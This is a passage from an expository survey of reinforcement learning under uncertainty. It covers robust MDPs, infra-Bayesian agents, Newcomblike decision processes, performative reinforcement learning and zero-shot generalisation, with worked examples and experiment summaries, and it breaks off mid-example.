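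Dynamic programming, the general method behind backward induction, handles one room at a time. In the first room, the worst p is 1, so the reward is 0. In the second room, the worst p for the bet is 0, so the agent declines. The guaranteed reward is therefore 0.

But p is the same number in both rooms, so it can't be 1 in one and 0 in the other. Suppose the agent accepts the bet half the time. Its expected reward is

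½(1 − p) + ½ × ½(2p − 1) = ¼,

whatever p is. The bet pays off when the first room doesn't, so it works like insurance, and working room by room misses this. If p could differ between the rooms, the worst case really would be 1 in the first and 0 in the second, and declining would be right.

With a set that factors by state, the agent can therefore calculate a worst-case value v(s) for each state s from the equation

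v(s) = max over π(s) of min over P(s) of Σ π(s, a) P(s, a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)],

where the sum runs over the actions a and the next states s′. One starts with any guess for v, computes the right-hand side, puts the answer back in, and repeats. Each round shrinks the error by at least a factor of γ.

In the 2005 theory, the uncertainty set factors further, over every state-action pair, so the best policy can be deterministic. If the set factors only by state, the agent may have to randomise. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states, two actions and a discount factor of ½, the best policy takes the first action with probability √3 − 1, or about 73%.

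Treating p as independent in the two rooms lowers the guarantee from ¼ to 0. Researchers have looked for other kinds of uncertainty set that avoid this pessimism but still work with dynamic programming. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that only sets that factor by state work in general. Some other sets work if the reward never depends on the next state, but a set that factors by state then always gives the same answers. Using links between states therefore means giving up dynamic programming.

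Without that restriction on the set, even finding the worst-case value of one fixed policy can be as hard as deciding whether a map has a round trip that visits every town once. Roughly, if the only reward is at the starting town, the worst case is the longest possible trip before returning there. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) is part of continuing work on easier cases.

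The shape of the set also affects whether learning helps. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions without knowing at first which is better. One leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0, and the agent then returns to the start. With γ = 0.9, an agent that tosses a coin every time earns an expected discounted reward of about 2.4, compared with about 4.3 for an agent that tosses a coin once, sees which state it reaches, and then always takes the good action.

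Now let the set also include every intermediate case, such as one where each action leads to the good state half the time. Nothing the agent learns helps in that case, so the best guarantee drops back to 2.4. The agent could still try to learn in case the real environment is more favorable, but doing so would not raise its maximin score.

### Infra-Bayesianism

A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each environment it considers possible and updates these probabilities as it makes observations. The main guarantees for such agents assume that the true environment, or a close enough model of it, is among them. This is hard to believe for an agent in the real world, because the world contains other agents at least as complicated as that agent.

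Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, is an attempt to do without that assumption. It allows two kinds of uncertainty. Ordinary uncertainty has probabilities, which the agent uses to take an average. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, has no meaningful probabilities, and the agent assumes the worst.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give a simplified account of the mathematics. The basic object is an affine measure, or "a-measure", which consists of a probability distribution μ over histories, a scale λ and an offset b. If f gives the reward for each history, the a-measure assigns it the value

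λ × (the average of f under μ) + b.

At the start, one can take λ = 1 and b = 0, so a policy's value under an a-measure is its expected reward. An infradistribution is a set of a-measures, and a policy's value under it is the lowest value under any a-measure in the set. The agent picks the policy for which this is highest. If hypotheses have known weights, the agent combines them by averaging their a-measures with those weights, and under Knightian uncertainty it puts all their a-measures into one set.

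So far this is maximin with some averaging inside it. The scale and the offset matter once the agent observes something. Suppose a light comes on with probability ½ under each of two models. The agent chooses between actions x and y if the light comes on, and has no choice to make if it stays off.

| | Light off | Light on, action x | Light on, action y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
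| Model 2 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

Before the light comes on, planning to do x is worth 5 under both models. Planning to do y is worth 7 under model 1 and 2 under model 2, so x is the maximin choice. Once the light comes on, x might bring 0, while y brings 4 for certain, so an agent that applies maximin again switches to y. It abandons its plan even though the observation was equally likely under both models.

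An infra-Bayesian agent keeps a record of what it would have earned with the light off. For model 1, the offset becomes ½ × 10 = 5, and for model 2 it stays at 0. The scale of the remaining part is ½ in each case. Then x is worth ½ × 0 + 5 = 5 under model 1 and ½ × 10 + 0 = 5 under model 2, while y is worth 7 and 2. These are the original numbers, so the agent still does x. (A final rescaling puts the values back on a standard scale without changing the ranking.)

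The agent thus acts much like an updateless one and is open to the same familiar objection, that it may end up with 0 when it could have had 4 for certain, because of rewards in a situation that didn't arise. To calculate the offset, it also needs to know what it would have earned in that situation, whereas a Bayesian agent can forget this.

A robust Markov decision process that factors by state avoids the conflict in another way. If the rewards with the light off and on could vary independently, the worst case for x would be 0 in both cases, so the agent would plan to do y from the start and have no reason to change that plan later.

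An infradistribution may also depend on the policy, so it can represent an environment containing a predictor. A standard robust Markov decision process can't, because its possible transitions are the same whichever policy the agent follows.

### The 2026 experiments

In a paper for a workshop at the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference, Aryal and colleagues report what they call the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles only stateless problems, where the agent faces the same options every round. At each step, it computes the worst-case value of each policy on a list, follows the one with the highest, and updates its a-measures. The program stores only the a-measures that can determine a worst case, much as one can describe a polygon by its corners.

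They first checked that the agent behaves like a Bayesian one when it has a single a-measure and therefore no Knightian uncertainty. The two agents' results were identical in four bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly pulls one of several arms that give random rewards.

The next test was a bandit with two arms. The first arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change at every step, and an opponent may choose them, so past results don't help predict future ones. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, because its lowest possible probability of reward is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first. The agent's regret is at most 0.3 per pull, when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. An agent that always pulls the first arm can have a regret of 0.5 per pull, when they are 0.3 and 0.8.

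For comparison, Aryal and colleagues used Bayesian agents, each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Some of these pull the first arm and do worse. But a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior, the obvious default, also pulls the second arm, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge. The test therefore doesn't show that a sensible Bayesian agent would do worse. It does show that an infra-Bayesian agent can choose an arm from the intervals alone, whereas a Bayesian agent also needs a prior.

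The paper measures success by worst-case regret, but the agent maximises its worst-case reward, and the two goals differ here. Pulling the first arm with probability 3/8 would limit the expected regret to about 0.19 per pull, below 0.3.

The third test was Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. One-boxing becomes the best policy when the predictor's accuracy reaches 0.55, according to the earlier formula. The agent took both boxes below that accuracy and only the opaque box above it.

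The agent was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. It also had no Knightian uncertainty to be cautious about. It succeeded because, like the program search, it compared policies in an environment that responds to policies. An evidential agent would also take one box if the predictor were accurate. The test therefore shows that the program can represent a policy-dependent environment, but provides little evidence about whether worst-case reasoning helps in one.

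The trap bandit is the most informative of the tests because the agent does learn in it. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world may be safe or risky. In a risky world, the arm that gives the reward more often is also a trap that occasionally gives a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities for which arm is which and Knightian uncertainty for whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents use probabilities for both, and either act greedily (taking whatever currently looks best) or use Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if it were true.

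| Chance that the world is risky | Agent and its prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian, none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian, none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
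| 1% | Thompson sampling, 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

When the world is mostly risky, the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need the right prior to do as well as a greedy Bayesian that has it. A greedy Bayesian with a badly wrong prior suffers a catastrophe in 65% of runs. It keeps pulling the trap arm because a risky world looks just like a safe one until the first catastrophe.

When the world is mostly safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution reduces its reward. Its median regret is 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the greedy Bayesian. The arms differ by 0.4 in reward per pull, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 pulls of the worse arm. The agent learns which arm gives more reward and then avoids it, because that is where a trap would be.

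How wrong the Bayesian agent's prior is also matters. The regrets in the table fit runs of about 100 pulls and a 1% chance of disaster on each pull of the trap arm. With those figures, each pull of the trap arm loses about 9.6 reward on average in a risky world and gains 0.4 in a safe one. Once a greedy Bayesian knows which arm gives more reward when no disaster happens, it should avoid that arm if it thinks a risky world is more than 4% likely. The badly wrong prior gave a risky world only a 1% chance. A Bayesian that started at 10% would have been far more cautious, so an agent can avoid most of these disasters and still use probabilities, as long as it isn't nearly certain that the world is safe.

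Maximin and minimax regret can choose different arms when the disaster is smaller. Suppose the penalty is 50 instead of 1,000. The trap arm then averages 0.2 in a risky world and 0.7 in a safe one, while the other arm averages 0.3 in both. Maximin still picks the other arm, even though it earns 0.4 less in a safe world and only 0.1 more in a risky one. If the choice must be a single arm, minimax regret picks the trap arm. With the original penalty of 1,000, both rules avoid the trap arm.

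Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on the agent's regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so its average loss per round isn't guaranteed to shrink. In the mostly safe world, that loss stays close to 0.4. Their program is also limited to small sets of hypotheses. They leave multi-step problems, where a choice affects later options, to future work.

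## Learning a policy when the environment responds to it

The agent that Aryal and colleagues tested took one box in Newcomb's problem because its program already contained the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. Most reinforcement learning agents start without such information and have to learn from the rewards they receive. In a policy-dependent environment, an agent that learns this way may earn half the reward it could have earned, or may never settle on a policy.

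### Timid cars

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car whose maker wants to know whether it should drive carefully or aggressively. The maker has the car pick one of the two styles at random each morning. Other drivers don't know which style it has picked, so they treat it the same either way. The car has far fewer accidents on careful days and its journeys are only slightly longer, so the maker sells thousands of careful cars.

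Other drivers then learn that these cars rarely take risks, and start cutting them off. Journeys become much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. Bell and colleagues cite reports of people taking advantage of cautious self-driving cars in this way on real roads.

The experiment correctly measured the effect of a careful day while the car's reputation stayed the same, but the maker needed to know the effect of a careful policy, which also changes the reputation.

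Bell and colleagues model such cases as a **Newcomblike decision process**. It extends a Markov decision process by letting the probabilities of the next state and the reward depend on the agent's policy as well as the current state and action. The model must also specify what would happen if the agent took an action that its policy never takes.

A game theorist might assume that the other drivers respond to the car's policy in whatever way is best for them. A Newcomblike decision process allows any response, so it can also model drivers who misjudge the risk of a crash or know only roughly how the car behaves. Bell and colleagues expect most real settings to be only partly Newcomblike, since most of what surrounds a car reacts to the car's actions rather than its policy.

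### Learning to take both boxes

Bell and colleagues study agents that learn a Q-value for each action in each state. A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward it can expect if it takes that action in that state and follows its policy afterwards. After each step, the agent moves the estimate a little towards the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for what comes next. It mostly takes the action with the highest Q-value, but sometimes tries another to explore.

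In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The agent one-boxes with probability p. The predictor knows p but not what the agent will do on a particular occasion, and she fills the opaque box with probability p. On average:

- taking one box earns 10p
- taking both boxes earns 10p + 5
- the policy as a whole earns p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

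| Probability of one-boxing | Q-value of one box | Q-value of both boxes | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But taking both boxes has the higher Q-value in every row, so the agent shifts towards it wherever it starts, and each shift lowers the value of its policy until it earns only 5. By then its estimates are accurate, because an agent with a reputation for two-boxing would get nothing from the opaque box.

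A policy is **strongly ratifiable** if every action it takes has the highest Q-value, given that the agent follows that policy. Two-boxing is the only strongly ratifiable policy here. One-boxing fails because a committed one-boxer could get 15 by taking both boxes once.

Bell and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind can settle only on a strongly ratifiable policy, at least in the states it keeps visiting. The theorem assumes that the agent's probability of taking an action with the highest Q-value approaches 1, and that its Q-values become accurate if its policy settles down. If the agent settled on a policy that used an inferior action, that action would end up with a lower Q-value than a better one, so the agent would change its policy.

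The usual methods for updating a table of Q-values meet the second condition if the agent never stops exploring, its learning rates are suitable, and the environment responds continuously to the policy. An agent that stops exploring only has to satisfy a weaker condition, that all the actions it still takes are equally good. Any deterministic policy satisfies this trivially, so an agent that stopped two-boxing early after some bad luck could remain a one-boxer.

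Ratifiable policies can also differ in value. Suppose an agent and an opponent with the same policy each choose *a* or *b*. The agent gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and 0 otherwise. Always choosing *a* is ratifiable and earns 2, but so are always choosing *b*, which earns 1, and choosing *a* with probability 1/3, which earns 2/3 on average. An agent that starts out choosing *a* less than a third of the time will earn more on average from *b* and drift towards it.

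### What the predictor can foresee

These results assume that the predictor knows the agent's probabilities but not its actions. If she could foresee the action, one-boxing would always earn 10 and two-boxing 5. Bell and colleagues point out that this version is an ordinary Markov decision process, so an ordinary agent can learn to one-box.

*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) reports an experiment of this kind. A robot has to decide whether to repair an undersea oil leak while a partner decides about a second leak. The robot's costs are 2,000 if both repair, 3,000 if neither does, 4,000 if only the robot does and 1,000 if only its partner does. Not repairing therefore costs the robot 1,000 less, whatever the partner does. But in the Newcomb version, the partner's choice matches the robot's with a fixed probability,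 and repairing has the lower expected cost once that probability exceeds 0.75.

The robot trained for 10,000 steps using SARSA, a standard method for learning Q-values, and Meyer and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs. The robot learned to repair when a match was very likely and not to repair when it was very unlikely. When the probability of a match was near 0.75, the robot chose more or less at random.

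Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for computer programs. Someone who has read a program's source code may know how likely the program is to take each action without knowing which random numbers it will draw.

### Death in Damascus

In a story that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1976, a man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already predicted which city the man will be in and decided to go there, and the man dies if they are in the same city.

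Let survival be worth 10, and let the man stay with probability p. In Bell and colleagues' version, Death waits in Damascus with the same probability p. Staying then earns 10(1 − p), fleeing earns 10p, and the policy earns

p × 10(1 − p) + (1 − p) × 10p = 20p(1 − p).

Both deterministic policies earn 0. The best policy is to toss a fair coin, which earns 5. This could not happen in a Markov decision process, which always has a deterministic policy among its best ones.

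The coin toss is also strongly ratifiable, because staying and fleeing are equally good when p is ½. The theorem therefore allows an agent to learn it, but whether the agent does depends on how it explores. An ε-greedy agent takes the action with the highest Q-value with probability 1 − ε and otherwise tries something else, and ε shrinks over time. It never gets close to a fair coin toss. If staying looks better, the agent almost always stays, Death almost always comes to Damascus, and the Q-value of staying falls until fleeing looks better. At ε = 0.01, the agent earns about 0.2 per round.

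A softmax agent can do better because it chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's Q-value and β is an adjustable "temperature". At a high temperature it chooses almost evenly among the actions. As the temperature falls, smaller differences between Q-values are enough to make it favour one action.

Bell and colleagues tested softmax agents on a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to flee with probability 2/3, which earns an average reward of about 6.7. They lowered the temperature as n^(−α), where n is the number of rounds so far, and checked each agent after 5,000 rounds. They counted a run as a success if the agent's Q-value for fleeing was at least 5.5, because always fleeing earns only 5.

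The experiment used 20,000 trials for each value of α in steps of 0.025, and 510,000 for each step of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55. Agents reliably found the best policy if the temperature fell slowly enough. The success rate has an unexplained kink at α = 0.5, which kept appearing in repeated experiments. After 5,000 rounds, the temperature is about 0.08 if α is 0.3, but only 0.014 if α is 0.5. At 0.014, even a small error in the Q-values makes the agent choose one city almost every time.

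### Agents that never settle

Every continuous Newcomblike decision process has a strongly ratifiable policy. A process is continuous if a small change in the policy's probabilities changes the rewards and transitions only slightly. For example, a predictor who estimates those probabilities by sampling the agent's behaviour responds continuously.

Without continuity, there may be no ratifiable policy. Suppose the agent stays in Damascus with probability p, and Death goes to Damascus if p is at least ½ and to Aleppo otherwise. Then fleeing is better when p is at least ½, and staying is better when p is lower, so no policy is ratifiable.

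Even when a ratifiable policy exists, an agent may be unable to reach it. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which the only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each one a third of the time. When a softmax agent gets close to this policy, what it learns from experience moves it away. They prove that an agent that keeps exploring while its temperature falls to zero will almost surely never settle on a policy.

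They also describe a simpler game, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the same probabilities as the agent. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. They conjecture that neither softmax agents with slowly falling temperatures nor ε-greedy agents converge in this game. In five runs with ε fixed at 0.01, the agent kept switching between the three moves, staying with each one for longer and longer.

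Whether this does any harm depends on the problem. The only ratifiable policy in the rock-paper-scissors game is to mix the three moves equally, which earns −3 per round because the agent wins a third of the time and loses a third of the time. Always playing rock would earn 0 because every round would be a draw. The ε-greedy agent plays one move 99% of the time, so it averages about −0.09, much better than if it had settled on the ratifiable policy. In Death in Damascus, however, failing to settle loses the agent nearly all its reward.

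An agent might take each action a steady fraction of the time even if its policy keeps changing. For problems with a single state and agents that become nearly deterministic, Bell and colleagues prove that this can happen only if every action with a lasting share would be equally good if the agent took only that action. Rock-paper-scissors meets this condition because always playing the same move earns 0, whichever move it is. Newcomb's problem doesn't, because always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 5.

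### What an ordinary policy gradient leaves out

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's probabilities directly, in the direction estimated to raise its reward. This looks like the comparison of whole policies that Newcomb's problem requires, so one might expect these methods to learn to one-box. Bell and colleagues leave them to future work, but their example is simple enough to check this expectation by hand.

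Write Q₁ and Q₂ for the Q-values of one-boxing and two-boxing, both of which depend on p. The value of the policy is pQ₁ + (1 − p)Q₂. By the product rule, its slope is

(Q₁ − Q₂) + (p × slope of Q₁ + (1 − p) × slope of Q₂).

The first bracket is 10p − (10p + 5) = −5, the effect of one-boxing more often while the predictor behaves as before. The second is p × 10 + (1 − p) × 10 = +10, the effect of the predictor filling the box more often. The true slope is their sum, +5, which matches the slope of 5 + 5p.

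An ordinary policy gradient estimates only the first bracket. It compares actions taken under the current policy, and a full box adds the same amount to the reward for either action, so the comparison leaves out the predictor's response. The method therefore lowers p until the agent always takes both boxes, as a method based on Q-values does.

The omission is sometimes harmless. In Death in Damascus, both brackets equal 10 − 20p, so the ordinary gradient has the correct sign but half the correct size, and small steps still lead to the fair coin toss. The ordinary gradient omits nothing when the predictor foresees the action itself, because one-boxing then earns 10 and two-boxing earns 5 whatever the policy is, and the ordinary slope is +5.

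In a third, intermediate case, the predictor draws a sample from the agent's policy. The learning method could then treat that sample as another choice by the agent and credit it with the reward. This supplies the missing +10, but someone has to know about the sample and build it into the method. So policy gradients solve Newcomb's problem only if the prediction tracks the individual action or the gradient includes the environment's response.

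*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) derives the full gradient for problems with many states. This gradient is the ordinary one plus two terms, one for how the policy changes the rewards and one for how it changes the transitions. Calculating those two terms directly requires a model of how the environment responds to the policy.

### Stable and optimal policies

Their work belongs to performative reinforcement learning, a field that Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic introduced in *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The word "performative" comes from research on predictions that change what they predict. Basu and colleagues give the example of a bank that approves loans for applicants whose credit scores are above a threshold. The bank's approval rate affects people's finances and therefore the scores of later applicants, so the best threshold for today's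 applicants may not be the best in the long run.

Let M(π) be the environment that policy π brings about, and let V(π, M) be the value of π in environment M. Then:

- π is **performatively stable** if V(π, M(π)) ≥ V(π′, M(π)) for every policy π′
- π is **performatively optimal** if V(π, M(π)) ≥ V(π′, M(π′)) for every policy π′

A stable policy is the best one for the environment it brings about. An optimal policy earns the most when each policy is judged in the environment that policy brings about. Stability is nearly the same as strong ratifiability, since a policy that takes only the best actions in every state of a fixed environment earns the most possible there. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is stable and earns 5, while one-boxing is optimal and earns 10.

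The usual way to look for a stable policy is repeated retraining. Someone deploys a policy, waits for the environment to respond, finds the best policy for the new environment, and deploys that. If the first policy in Newcomb's problem is to one-box, the box is full and the first retraining switches to two-boxing. Once the environment responds, the reward drops from 10 to 5, and further retraining doesn't change the policy.

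In Death in Damascus, repeated retraining goes back and forth between the two cities forever. Mandal and colleagues prove that adding a regulariser, a term in the objective that discourages extreme policies, makes retraining converge to a stable policy under certain assumptions about how the environment responds. An entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for randomising, shows how this can work. If the bonus is λ times the policy's entropy, each retraining replaces p with

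1 / (1 + exp(−10(1 − 2p)/λ)).

If λ is greater than 5, each round brings p closer to ½, and the man ends up tossing a fair coin. With a smaller bonus, he overreacts to Death's last move.

Stable and optimal policies can also be close or identical. If the opaque box in Newcomb's problem held 4 instead of 10, the value of a policy would be 5 − p, and two-boxing would be optimal as well as stable. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) bounds the distance between the two kinds of policy in a class of larger problems. But stability alone doesn't guarantee good performance. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes forecasters whose published probabilities influence the event they are about. Such a forecaster can usually find a self-fulfilling forecast, but that forecast can still score arbitrarily badly by the measure of success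 in use.

Basu and colleagues compared their method with two methods that aim for stability. They tested all three in a gridworld, a small simulated grid that an agent moves around, which they say is the only benchmark available in this field. They ran each method for 1,000 iterations with 20 random seeds. Their method reached an average value of about 18, or 11 with an entropy bonus. One of the stability methods settled almost immediately and stayed near 0, and the other didn't improve noticeably either.

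Their theory is weaker than these results suggest. They describe the method as converging to optimal policies, but the proof only limits how far it can fall short of them. Even in a special class of environments where the bound is tighter, that limit is at least R/(1 − γ), where R is the largest possible reward per step. If R is 1 and γ is 0.9, the proof allows the method to end up 10 below the best policy, and no policy can earn more than 10.

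### Trying nearby policies

An agent can also estimate the full gradient without modeling how the environment responds. In Newcomb's problem, it could one-box 51% of the time for a while, then 49% of the time. Once the predictor has adjusted to each policy, the first earns 7.55 and the second earns 7.45. Dividing the difference of 0.10 by the 0.02 difference in one-boxing probability gives the true slope of +5, because this compares policies instead of actions.

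Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, developed this idea into an algorithm for problems with many states and actions. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Pick a random direction in which to shift the policy's probabilities, keeping their total at 1 in each state.
2. Shift the policy slightly in that direction and slightly in the opposite one, and evaluate each version in the environment it brings about.
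3. Repeat this for many directions, and combine the differences into an estimate of the full gradient.
4. In each state, find the action that the gradient favours most, and move the policy a small fraction of the way towards nearly always taking it.

The algorithm keeps every action's probability above a small minimum, so that the shifted policies are still valid and the gradient stays finite.

Chen and Huang assume that the environment responds smoothly to the policy and that the agent spends at least a certain share of its time in every state. They also add an entropy bonus, which must be strong enough compared with the environment's response. Under these conditions, any policy that no small change appears to improve is the best policy overall, so the algorithm can't get stuck on an inferior one. The number of policy evaluations grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the permitted shortfall,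 so halving ε takes about 16 times as many.

The entropy bonus also changes which policy counts as best. If λ is 5 in Newcomb's problem, the optimal policy one-boxes about 73% of the time and earns 8.7 before the bonus. The stable policy one-boxes about 27% of the time and earns 6.3. Seeking the optimal policy is still better, but the agent no longer gets the full 10.

Chen and Huang tested the algorithm in a simulation with five states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.95. The reward for an action equals the probability that the policy takes it, so more predictable policies earn more. A policy that chooses all four actions equally often earns 0.25 per step, for a discounted total of 5, while a deterministic policy earns 1 per step, for a total of 20. Repeated retraining and the new algorithm both started from the equal mixture. Retraining did not change the policy, because all four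 actions are equally good at that point and the entropy bonus favours mixing. The new algorithm improved the policy, whether or not the score included the bonus.

This success suggests that the method is useful, but it doesn't test the theorem's guarantee, because the theorem's conditions don't hold here. At the equal mixture, the full gradient is also zero, since shifting a little probability from one action to another gains as much as it loses. If the conditions held, the equal mixture would therefore be the best policy, and it isn't. The algorithm moves away from the equal mixture because each iteration changes the policy by a fixed fraction, however small the estimated differences are.

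It also used 802,000 evaluations, from 401 iterations with 1,000 directions per iteration and two policies per direction. A computer can calculate these values in a small simulation, but the maker of the self-driving car would have to put each slightly different driving style on the road and wait for other drivers to get used to it.

### Mixtures of policies

Researchers have also asked whether a learner can at least reach stability when the environment responds abruptly. The version of Death in Damascus with a sharp switch at ½ has no stable policy. But if the man chooses at random between two policies, one that stays with probability ½ and one that stays with a probability just below ½, and Death responds to whichever he draws, then Death is in each city half the time. The man earns almost exactly 5, and with Death split evenly between the cities, he couldn't do better by always staying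 or always fleeing.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that this works for predictive models in general, even when the population doesn't respond continuously. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) adds that under the restrictive conditions of earlier work, one can convert a stable mixture into a single stable model.

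The result doesn't carry over fully to reinforcement learning. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes two kinds of stability for a mixture of policies. In both, the environment responds to the policy drawn from the mixture, and a rival policy acts in the resulting environment. A mixture is globally stable if no rival would earn more on average. It is locally stable if no rival looks better when its advantage in each state is weighted by how often the mixture's policies visit that state, which amounts to considering only small changes.

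Mandal proves that a simple algorithm reduces the local stability gap to zero in any environment, even one that responds abruptly. The algorithm repeatedly raises the probabilities of actions with high Q-values, with larger increases in states the agent visits often. After T rounds, the gap has shrunk in proportion to 1/√T. But in Newcomb's problem, the gap is five times the average probability of one-boxing, so reducing it to zero means learning to take both boxes.

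Global stability can be impossible. In a simplified version of Mandal's counterexample, a traveller crosses two bridges in a row, keeping to the left or right on each. Either the left side is safe on both bridges and the right always collapses, or the right side is safe on both and the left always collapses. The environment chooses whichever arrangement is worse for the traveller's policy.

If the traveller's policies are all close to a coin toss at each bridge, with half leaning slightly left and half slightly right, both arrangements come up equally often and the traveller survives a quarter of the time. Changing the choice at only one bridge doesn't help, so the mixture is locally stable. But changing both choices together can help, as with the man who forgot which drawer held his passport. A rival who always kept left would survive in half of these environments, so the mixture isn't globally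 stable.

The rival policy of always keeping left does better only while the environment is responding to a different policy. If the traveller adopted it, the environment would make the left side collapse every time. No policy lets the traveller survive more than a quarter of the time once the environment has responded, so tossing a coin at each bridge is performatively optimal even though it is not globally stable.

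Mandal obtains approximate global stability by assuming that the policy can change the transition probabilities only within a limited range. If the probabilities after any action always stay within a total difference of ε from some fixed reference, the guaranteed gap approaches γε/(1 − γ)³. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this is 9, while the largest possible total reward is 10. Reducing ε to 0.0001 lowers the gap to 0.09. Mandal also proves that a learner with a limited number of trial runs can't always get the gap below about γε/(8(1 − γ)), which is much smaller than the guaranteed gap. This result needs more possible actions as the number of trial runs grows; with 20 actions and ε = 0.1, it covers learners with at most 83 runs.

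## Why policies fail in environments they were not trained on

The learners in the previous section earned their scores in the environments where they trained. But the maker of the self-driving car will also sell it in cities where none of its cars has driven. Policies often do much worse in new environments, even when those environments respond only to actions.

### Measuring the gap

The **generalisation gap** is a policy's average value in its training environments minus its average value in environments held back from training. If a policy solves 95% of its training mazes and 60% of new ones, the gap is 35 percentage points. The new mazes may come from the same generator as the training mazes or from a different distribution, such as one with larger mazes.

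For years, few researchers measured how well policies work in environments they were not trained on. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* how popular benchmarks such as the Atari video games tested each policy on exactly the environment it had trained on. When researchers made small changes to an environment, policies often did badly, and some failed just because a new random seed gave them a different start.

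Kirk and colleagues describe a collection of environments by a **context**, which is a seed or a list of settings that stays fixed during an episode (one run from start to finish). The context determines everything about the environment except which actions are available, so each context gives one level, such as one maze layout. Whoever designs a test has to decide:

1. what varies between levels (the layout, the physics, the reward or only the appearance)
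2. which levels are for training and which for testing, and whether both sets come from the same distribution
3. how many levels and how many steps of practice the learner gets
4. whether the policy observes the context
5. whether the policy may go on training during the test

The survey covers "zero-shot" tests, in which the policy is not trained any further in the test environment. The policy may still have a memory and react to what happened earlier in the episode.

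Researchers use OpenAI's Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, to test how well policies perform on levels they were not trained on. In the standard procedure, they train a policy for 25 million steps on 200 levels of a game, then test it on levels drawn from the game's full range. The policy sees only a small colour image of the game, not the seed that generated the level.

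*Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites experiments by Benjamins and colleagues in which giving the policy direct access to the context did not always help. The context may also be unavailable after training. For example, a simulator can give a robot the exact friction of the floor, but the robot won't be given this number on a real floor, so a policy that relies on it may be useless outside the simulator.

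### When a small gap means little

Suppose three policies get these scores out of 100:

| Policy | Training levels | New levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| B | 58 | 55 | 3 |

The random policy has no gap because it learned nothing that could fail to carry over. Kirk and colleagues suggest that someone might prefer a policy like B for a new setting, since its performance is less likely to fall far below what it was in training. This makes sense if an unexpected drop would be harmful, but A still earned more on the new levels. They recommend judging policies mainly by their test scores, and using the gap to break ties or when assurance matters more than average reward.

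The gap between average training and test rewards can disappear because the test levels are easier than the training levels. If the two sets score rewards on different scales, subtracting one average from the other doesn't give a meaningful number. Testing on a single new level is also risky, because researchers may end up with a method that suits only that level.

Even a correctly measured gap may not show why a policy failed. A Procgen seed changes many features of a level at once, so the experimenter can't tell which of them the policy failed to handle. Kirk and colleagues therefore want benchmarks that combine generated levels with settings the experimenter can change one at a time. The experimenter also can't tell from a lower reward alone whether the policy has lost its competence or is competently pursuing the wrong goal (goal misgeneralisation).

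### Three doors

Some of the gap comes from how learners handle uncertainty. Suppose a prize is behind one of three doors, and training leaves the agent with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for them. The agent opens one door at a time, and the goal is to find the prize in as few tries as possible.

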